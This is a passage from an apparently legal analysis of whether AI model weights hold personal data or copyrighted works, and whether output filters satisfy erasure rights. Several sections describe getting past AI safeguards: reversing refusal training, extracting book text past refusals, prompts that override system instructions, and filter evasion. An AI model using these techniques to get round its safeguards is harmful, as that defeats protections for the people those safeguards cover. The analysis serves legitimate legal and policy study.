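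An authority that finds unlawful training can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the data concerned. Where partial erasure is impossible, it may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. The EDPB lets authorities consider whether a measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would remedy the violation. The cost of retraining can therefore affect what an authority orders, even though Article 17(1) does not mention it.

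Developers may cite the opinion's recommendation of output filters, but it lists them among measures that reduce the effect on people when a developer relies on legitimate interests. The EDPB warns against confusing such measures with those the GDPR requires anyway. A filter can therefore strengthen the developer's case for processing the woman's data without fulfilling her request to erase them.

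### Personal data for whom?

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this in *EDPS v SRB*, according to its press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a random code in place of each name, and Deloitte could not access the register linking codes to people.

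The Court held that such data are not necessarily personal for everyone, because the recipient may be unable to identify anyone. But the Board's duty to inform people about who would receive their data depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the data, not on whether Deloitte could.

*Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) draws two conditions from the judgment for a recipient who claims to hold no personal data. The recipient must be unable to lift the protective measures, and the measures must also prevent identification by other means, such as comparison with public information. A business that uses a chatbot only through the developer's filter could perhaps meet both conditions, because it can't switch the filter off and, if the filter works, nobody at the business can get the woman's address.

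Suppression may therefore affect whether that customer handles her data at all. But she addressed her request to the developer, and suppression makes less difference there because the developer can run the model without the filter. By analogy with the Board's duty to inform, whether the weights contain her personal data should depend on the developer's own means of identifying her.

The judgment helps even less with published weights. Deloitte needed a register it didn't have to attach a name to a comment, but someone who downloads a model and types the woman's name needs no register, because the output puts the name and the address together. Stalla-Bourdillon also notes that the Court considered only the expected recipient, not outsiders who might obtain the data. The EDPB includes them, so a developer should consider what would happen if its weights leaked.

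### The 40 pages under both views

If the developer still has the training set, then on Hamburg's 2024 view the woman can ask it to erase her data from its copies of the 40 pages. She can also ask it to correct or erase what the chatbot produces about her, which in practice means a filter. The developer does not have to change the weights, and a company that downloads them has no duty to her just for storing them. If a stranger gets round the filter and obtains her address, the output is personal data, but on this view the weights still are not.

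In the EDPB's view, the developer has to test the weights with the output filter off. If a person's name alone produces their address once in a hundred attempts, a script will probably get it within minutes. That chance of extraction is hard to call insignificant, so the developer holds the address in the weights regardless of what its chatbot shows.

If the model produces her real address once in ten million attempts, a stranger would need about 6.9 million attempts for an even chance of seeing it, and would have no way to tell it from the millions of wrong ones. The developer's case would be stronger still if the model produced her real address no more often than an invented address in the same town, since it may then be guessing.

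The EDPB's test covers everyone in the training data, so a model isn't anonymous if even one person's data can be extracted from it. Large public models will probably fail for that reason. But Article 17 entitles the woman to erasure of data about her, and a model that has memorised a politician's birthday doesn't necessarily hold her address. The developer may owe duties over the weights in general and still have none of her data to erase. Someone has to test for her data in particular to find out. The EDPB's optional safeguards include letting people report what they got a model to produce, and how, so that the developer can reproduce the output and try unlearning.

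Pesch firmly agrees with the EDPB about the weights but leaves some room for filters. Removing one person's data from a model can apparently make other people's data easier to extract, so a filter might serve the interests at stake better in individual cases. This practical argument is sound, but it doesn't make filtering a form of erasure, and anyone relying on it would have to show that removal would expose other people's data.

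### California's answer

California has a statute on this question, Assembly Bill 1008, whose first versions listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among the formats in which personal information can exist. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), industry groups objected that weights are just mathematical values and contain no personal data. The bill's author replied that a language model is in effect a form of compression, like a .zip file, and that a business could use a model to sell personal information.

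The author then agreed to replace the reference to weights with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The governor signed the bill in September 2024, and the change took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

The new wording may make suppression easier to defend, even though it seems to favor people who want their data out of models. Francis and colleagues describe an analysis for the state Assembly, which suggests that a business could meet a deletion request by filtering inputs and outputs, excluding the data from training, fine-tuning the model or changing its weights directly. The wording itself could also support filtering, since a system with a perfect filter would arguably no longer be capable of outputting the information. But the analysis is not part of the statute,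 and the state's attorney general and privacy agency have yet to settle what the wording means.

The woman would probably get little from this law even if she lived in California. The right to deletion covers information that a business has collected from the consumer, and the developer took hers from other people's websites. The law also exempts some publicly available information, including information that a business reasonably believes is lawfully available from widely distributed media. A newspaper story about a fundraiser may qualify. The bill's author wanted to exclude scraped data from that exemption but agreed to drop the idea.

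### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, published in November 2025, proposed a new definition of personal data in the GDPR, which the Commission presented as writing the Court's relative approach into the regulation. Under that definition, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. A company that received a model could have used this to argue that it held no personal data, though a published model that produces information about a person when given their name would still have been a hard case.

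That change has since been withdrawn from the proposal. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, welcomes the withdrawal in a paper of October 2026 but warns that attempts to revive the new definition continue. He believes the definition would fundamentally undermine data protection, in breach of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Lawgent, the law firm that commissioned the paper, summarises it in *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

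Another proposed change is still pending. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, approved a text with a new Article 88bis on processing personal data "in the context of AI". The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), reads the article as a presumption that AI companies have an overriding legitimate interest. By noyb's reading, companies could use what people typed into chats decades ago without asking them, even if those people had never been their customers. noyb adds that the Commission used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights, and that American companies with huge stores of data would gain most.

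The Commission argues that it is simplifying the rules for European companies while keeping a high level of protection. Supporters can add that the EDPB already accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis for training, so a general rule would mainly replace a long case-by-case inquiry. But in that inquiry, an authority asks whether the company needs the data and whether people could have expected the use, and if noyb's reading is correct, the new article would decide much of this in advance. The Council's position isn't law yet, because the European Parliament also has to agree.

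Article 88bis would weaken one of the woman's grounds for erasure, since she would find it harder to argue that the developer had no legal basis for processing her address. It wouldn't settle whether the weights contain that address. She could still object, because the Council's text refers to the existing right under Article 21. noyb correctly dismisses the reference as adding nothing, but it does mean that the right survives and that erasure remains possible after an objection.

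The Commission's original proposal also covered health data and other special categories that a developer had tried to avoid collecting. A developer that found such data in its model would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead prevent the data from being used in outputs or disclosed to others. Suppression would then be a lawful substitute for removing data about the woman's illness, though not her address. Nothing in the current GDPR expressly allows that substitution.

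## Whether a model's weights are a copy of a protected work

The local newspaper that covered the woman's fundraiser has a different complaint from hers, because its copyright covers the wording of its article and not the facts. A developer can copy that wording when it downloads the page to train a model, when the model's weights retain the article, and when a chatbot prints the article for a user. An output filter affects only the last of these. If the weights are themselves a copy, the developer continues to infringe even with the filter in place, unless an exception applies.

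EU law defines copying broadly. Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, the main EU copyright directive, covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", whether temporary or permanent. Even so, courts paid little attention to the model itself until November 2025, as Lemley and Cooper observe in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026). That month a London judge ruled that one model's weights were not an infringing copy, and a week later a Munich court ruled that another company's models did contain copies.

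### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, a German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in reply to very simple prompts. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, OpenAI didn't dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* quotes the judgment's summary of GEMA's argument that the outputs were not "double creations" (works that two people happen to make independently), because they came from training and storage in the model.

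The Munich Regional Court largely agreed. Training can extract information from a text, such as which words tend to follow which, or it can transfer the text itself into the weights. The court used "memorisation" only for the second, and it found that the models behind ChatGPT 4 and 4o had memorised the lyrics. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court considered it irrelevant that the models hold the lyrics as probability values and not as plain text, because the lyrics can be retrieved. The Hamburg Commissioner had concluded from much the same technical fact that models store no personal data.

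OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them by computer. A 2019 EU directive defines such mining as automated analysis that generates information, for example "patterns, trends and correlations". The court held that the exception permits copies only for analysis, and only if they don't interfere with the rights holder's exploitation of the work. A complete lyric in the weights is not information about the lyric, so the exception did not cover it.

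The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. It also held OpenAI liable for damages, to be set in later proceedings, and ordered it to disclose information about its use of the lyrics and the resulting profits. The court rejected only GEMA's claim that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters had infringed their personality rights.

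A filter would satisfy only half of that order, because ChatGPT would stop printing the lyrics but OpenAI would still be storing them. To comply fully, OpenAI could remove the lyrics from the weights. It could also comply without changing the weights, by running the models on servers outside Germany and filtering what German users see. Moving the servers to another EU country would be risky, since the same directive applies there and a local court might follow the Munich ruling.

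OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Both sides had suggested asking the CJEU how to interpret the directive, but the regional court decided the question itself.

### Six melodies and 176 attempts

The same chamber of the Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, ruling for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose product generates songs from short prompts. Conventus Law reports that the case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings, which it obtained by bypassing YouTube's download protection.

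GEMA's prompts gave the lyrics, title and a style but did not specify melody, harmony or rhythm. The outputs still had the original melodies. The court reasoned that a composer could set the same words to different music, so the melodies must have come from the model. Suno replied that its weights could not hold even 1% of its training data. The court found this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that the model held these six works, and research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data.

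In the OpenAI case, the court had described the lyrics as taken over completely. In the Suno case, it required only that the weights take over part of the content itself, since audio models discard detail by design. It compared this loss of detail to that in an MP3 file, which keeps only what people can hear, and compared the scattering of information across the weights to the way a progressive JPEG stores an image.

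GEMA had entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court held that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the prompt, the weights and the resulting probabilities stay the same. This is correct, but repetition does give a rare output more chances to appear. The court could have tested whether the matches were due to chance by running the same number of prompts for songs that Suno had never trained on, as Hayes and colleagues did with emails. Still, a recognisable match to a whole melody is unlikely to occur by chance, even in 176 attempts.

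The court prohibited four acts, and a filter would affect them differently:

| Act | Would an effective output filter end it? |
|---|---|
| Copying the works in the United States for training | No, because that copying comes before any output |
| Holding the memorised works in weights on German servers | No, because the weights stay the same |
| Offering the public a model from which the works can be retrieved | Probably, if users can no longer retrieve them |
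| Producing outputs that contain the works | Yes, for as long as the filter works |

On the third act, the court held that Suno communicated the works to the public by offering the model, because the works could be retrieved through its interface, whether or not anyone did so. A good filter would make that finding hard to support. But GEMA also won on the second act, which doesn't depend on the interface. And adding a filter later doesn't remove liability for past infringement. Under German law, it usually doesn't end the claim to an injunction either, because courts presume that an infringer will repeat the act unless it signs an undertaking backed by a penalty.

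Conventus Law points out that the ruling makes a provider directly liable only if the model has memorised the works and reproduces them in response to open-ended prompts. A provider whose system reproduces a song only when a user steers it towards the tune would fall under the rules for intermediaries, where liability depends on the provider's role and intent. A filter that catches ordinary requests but not determined ones could move a provider into that category. Suno can appeal the ruling.

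### No images in the weights

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs, after Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples.

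Output suppression had in practice ended that part of the dispute, but without a ruling that suppression is enough. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a December judgment on the form of the order and permission to appeal, the High Court of England and Wales dismissed the abandoned claims. It required the order to state that Getty had pursued them until closing submissions, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them.

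The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made abroad. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty objected to the import and distribution of the model in the UK, arguing that making the weights there would have infringed its copyright. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim on 4 November 2025. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* recounts that she accepted that something intangible can be an "article" under the statute, but found that the weights had never contained or stored a copy of Getty's photographs. The weights were therefore not an infringing copy, even though making them had involved copying.

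Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy without being an actual copy, and that the court should look at how the article was made. The judge looked instead at what the article contains. She treated the weights much like a word count that a scholar makes from a photocopied novel. The scholar may infringe by photocopying the novel, but the word count is not a copy of it.

The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court inferred that the model contained the lyrics because it had output them, while the London judge found that the weights stored none of the works. The London finding doesn't extend to every image in the training data, since Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered around a hundred training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion in 2023. No English court has yet decided what follows when a claimant proves that a model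 memorised the claimant's work.

On the High Court's view, a developer whose weights hold no copy has no infringement in them to fix, and a filter matters only for outputs. If Getty's reading prevails, the objection would be to how the developer made the model, so neither adding a filter nor fine-tuning the weights would resolve it. The developer would need a licence or a new model. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on all its grounds because the question was new and could affect software generally. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

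### Objections to treating memorisation as copying

Critics of the Munich rulings say the court confused a by-product of learning with a work. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* warns that treating a model's internal representations as reproductions blurs the line between a work and auxiliary material. The objection is persuasive for most of what a model learns, because nobody owns facts such as that "night" often rhymes with "light". It is weaker for a complete lyric, because the model then outputs the songwriter's own sequence of words.

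Suno's more technical objection was that a reproduction needs a stable storage state with an address, which anyone can read again regardless of context. No file in the model corresponds to "Daddy Cool", and the tune appears only with the right prompt and the right random choices. The court answered that someone with full access to the weights has stable access to the work, and that the law doesn't require repeatable playback anyway. The comparison with a JPEG supports the court on scattered storage, but Suno's model, unlike a JPEG decoder, did not return the same result every time.

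Other critics argue that users, not providers, should answer for what a chatbot produces. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) take this view in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with funding from Google. People who make this argument often compare a model to a video recorder, but Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the comparison. A recorder copies whatever its owner puts in front of it, while a model produces some works much more readily than others because of choices its developer made in training. Their point is convincing where a short, neutral prompt produces a whole song, but a user who types in half an article and asks for the rest contributes more.

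In the Suno case, the court added that if current technology can't prevent memorisation, the mining exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. A few memorised songs could then make a developer's training of an entire model unlawful in Germany. The court reasoned that authors receive no payment under the exception, so extending it to memorised works would leave them unprotected, and that the provider should bear the risk. This explains why GEMA should have a remedy for its six songs, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw the exception from works that a model never memorised.

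### When extraction is straightforward

American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised, but they have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything in its training data. The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the aid of a machine. A disk qualifies, even though people need a computer to read it. The definition sets no standard for how reliably the machine must produce the work.

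Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a functional approach and treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

Cooper's earlier paper with Grimmelmann set a lower threshold, under which a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it, however hard the text is to extract. Whether the model produces the work in use depends on the design of the whole system. On that account, a filter changes what users see but does not remove the copy.

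A developer has a stronger argument under the functional test. Suppose a chatbot's weights hold the newspaper's article, and the developer installs a filter that reliably blocks it. Users can no longer easily extract the article through the chatbot, so the developer could argue that the unchanged weights are no longer a copy.

The more natural reading is that a court should ask how easily someone can extract the work from the model itself, with any output filter off. If the filter counted, the developer could create a copy by switching it off, without copying anything. The same file would also be a copy on a researcher's computer, where no filter runs, but not on the developer's server. Copyright law treats a novel in an encrypted file as a copy of the novel, even if only one person has the key.

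If a developer instead fine-tunes the model until nobody can readily extract the article from it, even with full access, the weights themselves have changed, and under Lemley and Cooper's test they may no longer contain a copy. The Munich approach could lead to the same result. As MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* summarises it, a model can be a reproduction if it can regenerate protected content on request. A court would still have to decide whether a "request" includes a long series of prompts, or further training that brings the text back.

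A filter also makes memorisation harder to prove. GEMA established memorisation by comparing the songs with outputs. If Suno had blocked every matching output from the start, its weights would have been the same, but GEMA could hardly have shown memorisation without access to the unfiltered model. A rights holder in that position depends on a court to order access.

### How much of a book comes out

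In 2025, Cooper, Lemley and others measured memorisation of 50 books in 17 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model short passages from throughout each book and calculated the probability that it would continue each passage with the next 50 tokens word for word. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books.

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, was an exception for some famous titles. For about 42% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, it had at least an even chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly. An earlier Llama model of similar size reached that threshold for 4.4% of the novel. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.13%. The researchers later found that Llama 3.1 70B could generate nearly the whole *Harry Potter* novel from its opening words.

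By almost any test, then, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, but the case that it contains a copy of *Sandman Slim* is weak. A court has to decide the legal status of a set of weights work by work, so it can't infer much about the local newspaper's article from a bestseller that people quote all over the web.

Commercial systems with safeguards can reproduce just as much protected text. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and others reported tests in which they gave four systems the opening of a book, asked them to continue it, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first *Harry Potter* book without the researchers trying to get round their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after the researchers got round its refusals, while GPT-4.1 produced 4% before it refused to continue. Developers have since replaced all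 four models, so the figures are of little use for judging current products, but they show that suppression varied widely between companies at the time.

### Fair use and realistic conditions

A copy is not always an infringement. American law excuses fair use, which courts assess by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Even if the weights are a copy, suppressing the model's output can affect that assessment.

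In 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training on books was fair use, although the judge in the Meta case stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Neither company's model reproduced the books in its outputs to any significant extent. Anthropic had placed software between its model and users to block infringing text, and the judge in that case said the plaintiffs would have had a different case if users had seen infringing outputs. The lead plaintiff against Meta was Kadrey, whose *Sandman Slim* was very hard to extract from Llama.

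In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, a proposed submission in the New York litigation against OpenAI, Sag (2026) argues that courts should look at a model's outputs under realistic conditions to judge how far a use transforms the original. Under that approach, a filter that works for ordinary users would strongly favour the developer, even if a specialist could still extract some text. The low rates of copying that Barmina and colleagues found with everyday prompts would also help developers.

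The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and reached the opposite result from the California judges, mainly because the songs had reappeared in the outputs. It held that a model does not transform a work when it memorises and regenerates it. It also counted against Suno that the company had evaded YouTube's protection, a problem that no filter could have fixed.

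Fair use is harder to apply to published weights. A company that runs its own chatbot can show a court the filter its users face, but a company that publishes the weights can't control how people run them, so realistic conditions include use without any filter.

### Credible and effective countermeasures

The first generative AI case to reach the CJEU gives suppression a more definite role. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the main example in the case, an article on one of Like Company's sites reporting that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini added a 25-metre pool and a controversy over the plan, neither of which was in the article.

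Like Company relies on press publishers' separate right over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles. The case also mainly concerns retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches a web page while answering, so an article can appear in an answer even if the weights contain none of it.

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advises the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles and because training is not an online use of a press publication. He adds that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). His discussion of training includes a part on "the trained model in itself", but he warns that his views on these hypothetical matters are sometimes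 provisional and that he may refine them in later cases (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). If the judges follow his advice, they will decide the case without ruling on whether weights are a copy.

Szpunar distinguishes facts from expression in answers that draw on a retrieved article. A chatbot may repeat the facts, but its provider risks infringing if the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that a reader no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or another effective barrier to reach it. According to Rijo, Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly consent to such reuse, but he doesn't think the dolphin summary infringes.

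Szpunar would hold the provider responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Suppression would therefore be part of the test for liability. A provider whose filter blocks nearly all close copies might escape responsibility for the occasional one that gets through. The Munich court, by contrast, held Suno directly liable for outputs from open-ended prompts without considering how hard the company had tried to prevent them.

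A filter would not protect a provider whose product depends on replacing the articles, because either of the two situations is enough on its own. The test concerns who is responsible for the chatbot's use of press publications, so it doesn't make a memorised article in the weights lawful. The opinion isn't binding, and the judges had not ruled by 5 December 2026.

For the local newspaper, Szpunar's approach would make a good filter a substantial answer to a complaint about what the chatbot prints.

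## Blocking at the output: filters, refusals and name lists

A developer can install a filter much faster than it can change a model. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, 2026) points out that a developer can send a new instruction or an updated filter to every running copy of its system within minutes. It doesn't need the original training data to do so. The developer could therefore block the woman's address on the day she asks.

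### How a block works

If the developer accepts her request, an employee confirms who she is and adds an entry to a blocklist. The entry may be her name, her address or both, or an instruction for a classifier, a separate model that scores text for a property such as "contains a home address". When a user types a question, an input filter can check it before the model runs. If the input filter finds nothing, the model drafts an answer and an output filter checks the draft. If there is a match, the system withholds the answer, cuts out the address or shows a standard message instead. None of these steps changes the model's weights.

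Checking output against a list of exact phrases takes little compute and is predictable, but it catches only the spellings on the list. A classifier can also catch spellings that nobody listed. It scores each draft, and the system blocks drafts that score above a threshold the developer chooses. With a low threshold, the system catches more addresses but also blocks more harmless answers, such as the opening hours of a shop on the person's street.

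How much the filter protects her depends on whether its misses are random or follow a pattern. Say the unfiltered model produces her address once in a hundred attempts, and the filter catches 99% of those answers. If the misses are random, the address gets through once in 10,000 attempts, and a stranger needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of seeing it, up from 69. But misses usually follow a pattern. If the filter misses house numbers written out as words, a stranger who asks for that format gets past it every time and again sees the address about once in a hundred attempts.

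A developer can also add a line to the system's standing instructions telling the model not to reveal personal information. This is weaker than a separate filter because the model receives the instructions and the user's prompt together as text, so a cleverly worded prompt can override the instructions. Hutson and colleagues consider this good enough for low-risk consumer products, but not for a company that must show a regulator that disclosure is impossible or improbable.

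### Training a model to refuse

Chatbots also decline some requests without a filter because developers have trained them to. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's answers and the developer trains a second model to predict those scores. The developer then adjusts the first model's weights so that its answers get higher predicted scores. If the scorers reward refusals to give out home addresses, the model becomes likely to refuse.

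Hutson and colleagues class refusal training as output suppression and write that it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The label is reasonable, but refusal training does change the weights. It is a form of weight-level suppression, because it aims to change how the model responds to a request and may leave the memorised address recoverable. Hutson and colleagues also report that researchers reversed the refusal training of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a few hundred pairs of examples. That is too few to teach a model everything it had been refusing to produce, so most of that material must have survived in the weights.

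Refusal training's advantage over a filter is that it stays with the weights when someone downloads them, but that person can train it away. It suits general rules better than individual requests. To make a model refuse questions about a particular woman, a developer would probably have to write training examples that contain her name, which would train the model on her personal data again.

### The names ChatGPT would not print

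In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT failed when the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reports that typing the name anywhere in a conversation produced an error message and ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same effect. That prompt doesn't contain the name in its normal order, so the system was probably checking the model's answers as well as the users' questions.

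Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the failures to a hard-coded filter and lists five more names that triggered it: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. None of the names caused trouble in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models, or in its test site for developers. The block was therefore in ChatGPT rather than in the model, and a business that built its own chatbot on the API would not have had the block unless it added one.

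Some of the names have a likely explanation. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. The dispute ended when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written publicly about using the GDPR to make OpenAI delete his data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI responded to his deletion request by adding his name to the list, which would mean it blocked his name in the output instead of erasing his data.

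The other names are harder to explain. Turley, an American law professor, had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him, but he said OpenAI never contacted him. Zittrain, who teaches at Harvard, had not asked for a block. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation, yet ChatGPT printed his name. OpenAI told The New York Times that a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake (*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?*, 2024). The company declined to discuss individual cases, but a spokesman said ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy.

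The late theatre professor in the headline, David Mayer, shared his name with an alias used by a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list. His family said this had disrupted his travel, bank transactions and academic correspondence for years. ChatGPT's filter had the same fault, since it blocked the name regardless of whom it referred to. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

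Outsiders could also exploit the block. Ars Technica describes how Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, stopped a ChatGPT session with an image that contained a blocked name in barely legible type. A website owner could have added a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading the page. The block also drew attention to the people on the list, because users compiled the names and speculated about what each person had to hide. For a patient who wants strangers to leave her alone, an error message that appears only for her name may be worse than no filter.

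Turley objected that academics could be falsely accused and then "effectively erased by the program". Blocking his name removes the false accusation from ChatGPT's answers, but it also removes any mention of his books and articles.

### Asking OpenAI for removal

OpenAI now has a standard procedure, which it describes in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a help page it updated in May 2026. Anyone can apply, with or without an account. Applicants must supply:

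- the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's responses;
- links to the chats in which they appeared;
- detailed reasons why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate;
- proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID.

OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers whether the person has a role in public life, how old and sensitive the information is, whether it concerns a child, and what harm it could do. No single factor decides the outcome.

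The woman should do well under these criteria, since she is a private person and the information concerns her health and home. But as evidence she needs a chat in which her address appears. If ChatGPT rarely produces the address, she may have to ask dozens of times to get one. She may never see it if only an unusual prompt produces it, although someone more skilled could.

OpenAI offers to stop the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, but it doesn't explain how. It treats "erasure", "right to be forgotten" and "objection" as different names for this one kind of request. It doesn't offer to change the weights or delete her pages from its training data.

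The criteria closely resemble those for removing links from search results, which suits a procedure that only hides information. They fit Article 17 less well. Article 17 has an exception for freedom of expression, so OpenAI may weigh that freedom against any erasure request. But if a company has processed someone's data unlawfully, that person doesn't also have to show that the data are inaccurate, excessive or irrelevant.

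Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher who filed a complaint against OpenAI in Poland, had earlier also received a block instead of what he requested. He had asked what data the company held about him and how it had obtained and processed them. He writes that OpenAI at one point tried to comply by blocking the generation of data about him, which he calls "an obvious misunderstanding". Blocking doesn't give a person access to their data, and it makes it harder for them to find out what the model would otherwise produce.

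### noyb's two complaints

The privacy group noyb has asked regulators to decide whether blocking is enough. Its first complaint, filed with the Austrian authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune that he was the complainant (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024).

According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI said it could not correct Schrems's birth date. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all other information about him too. The woman might accept that, but a campaigner whose work depends on public attention would not. A more selective filter could perhaps hide only a birth date next to his name, but Schrems also has a right to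 have the wrong date corrected.

The complaint has moved slowly. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, records that the Austrian authority attempted a settlement and then, in September 2024, concluded that it wasn't solely responsible for the case. By January 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units. noyb's overview of such cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as pending in October 2026, almost two and a half years after filing.

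The second complaint is about a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his number of sons and his home town, and was close on the age gap between the two boys. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), he wrote to OpenAI and received a template reply.

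In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked the authority to temporarily restrict the processing of his data and suggested a fine. The complaint relied on the accuracy principle in Article 5 rather than on Article 17. Under that principle, a controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Because the duty is limited to reasonable steps, OpenAI could defend a filter more easily than under Article 17(1).

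OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT to search the web when a user asks about a person, and it no longer produces the story about Holmen. noyb says in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that the false data may still be in the model. It argues that the GDPR applies to data a company processes internally as much as to data it shares, so a company can't simply hide false information from users. It adds that Holmen can't be certain the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model.

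The legal point is sound if the model holds the false story, but that is doubtful. The training data probably contained no document accusing Holmen, so the model more likely generated the story from patterns in reports of other people's crimes. The true details might come from training data about him, or they might be guesses, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. A tester could compare these two explanations by switching off web search and asking many times about both Holmen and invented Norwegian names.

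If the model made the story up, retraining it without Holmen's data might not help, because the new model could make up another one. Web search or a good filter would then protect him better than removal. noyb itself asked for fine-tuning, which changes the weights but doesn't guarantee that all the data is gone.

Holmen would also have difficulty using OpenAI's current form, because OpenAI asks people who dispute a fact for reliable evidence and says it can't investigate for itself. He would have to prove he didn't commit a crime that never happened, perhaps with a police certificate. His complaint has moved to Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission now leads the case, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026.

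### What a filter misses and what it has to keep

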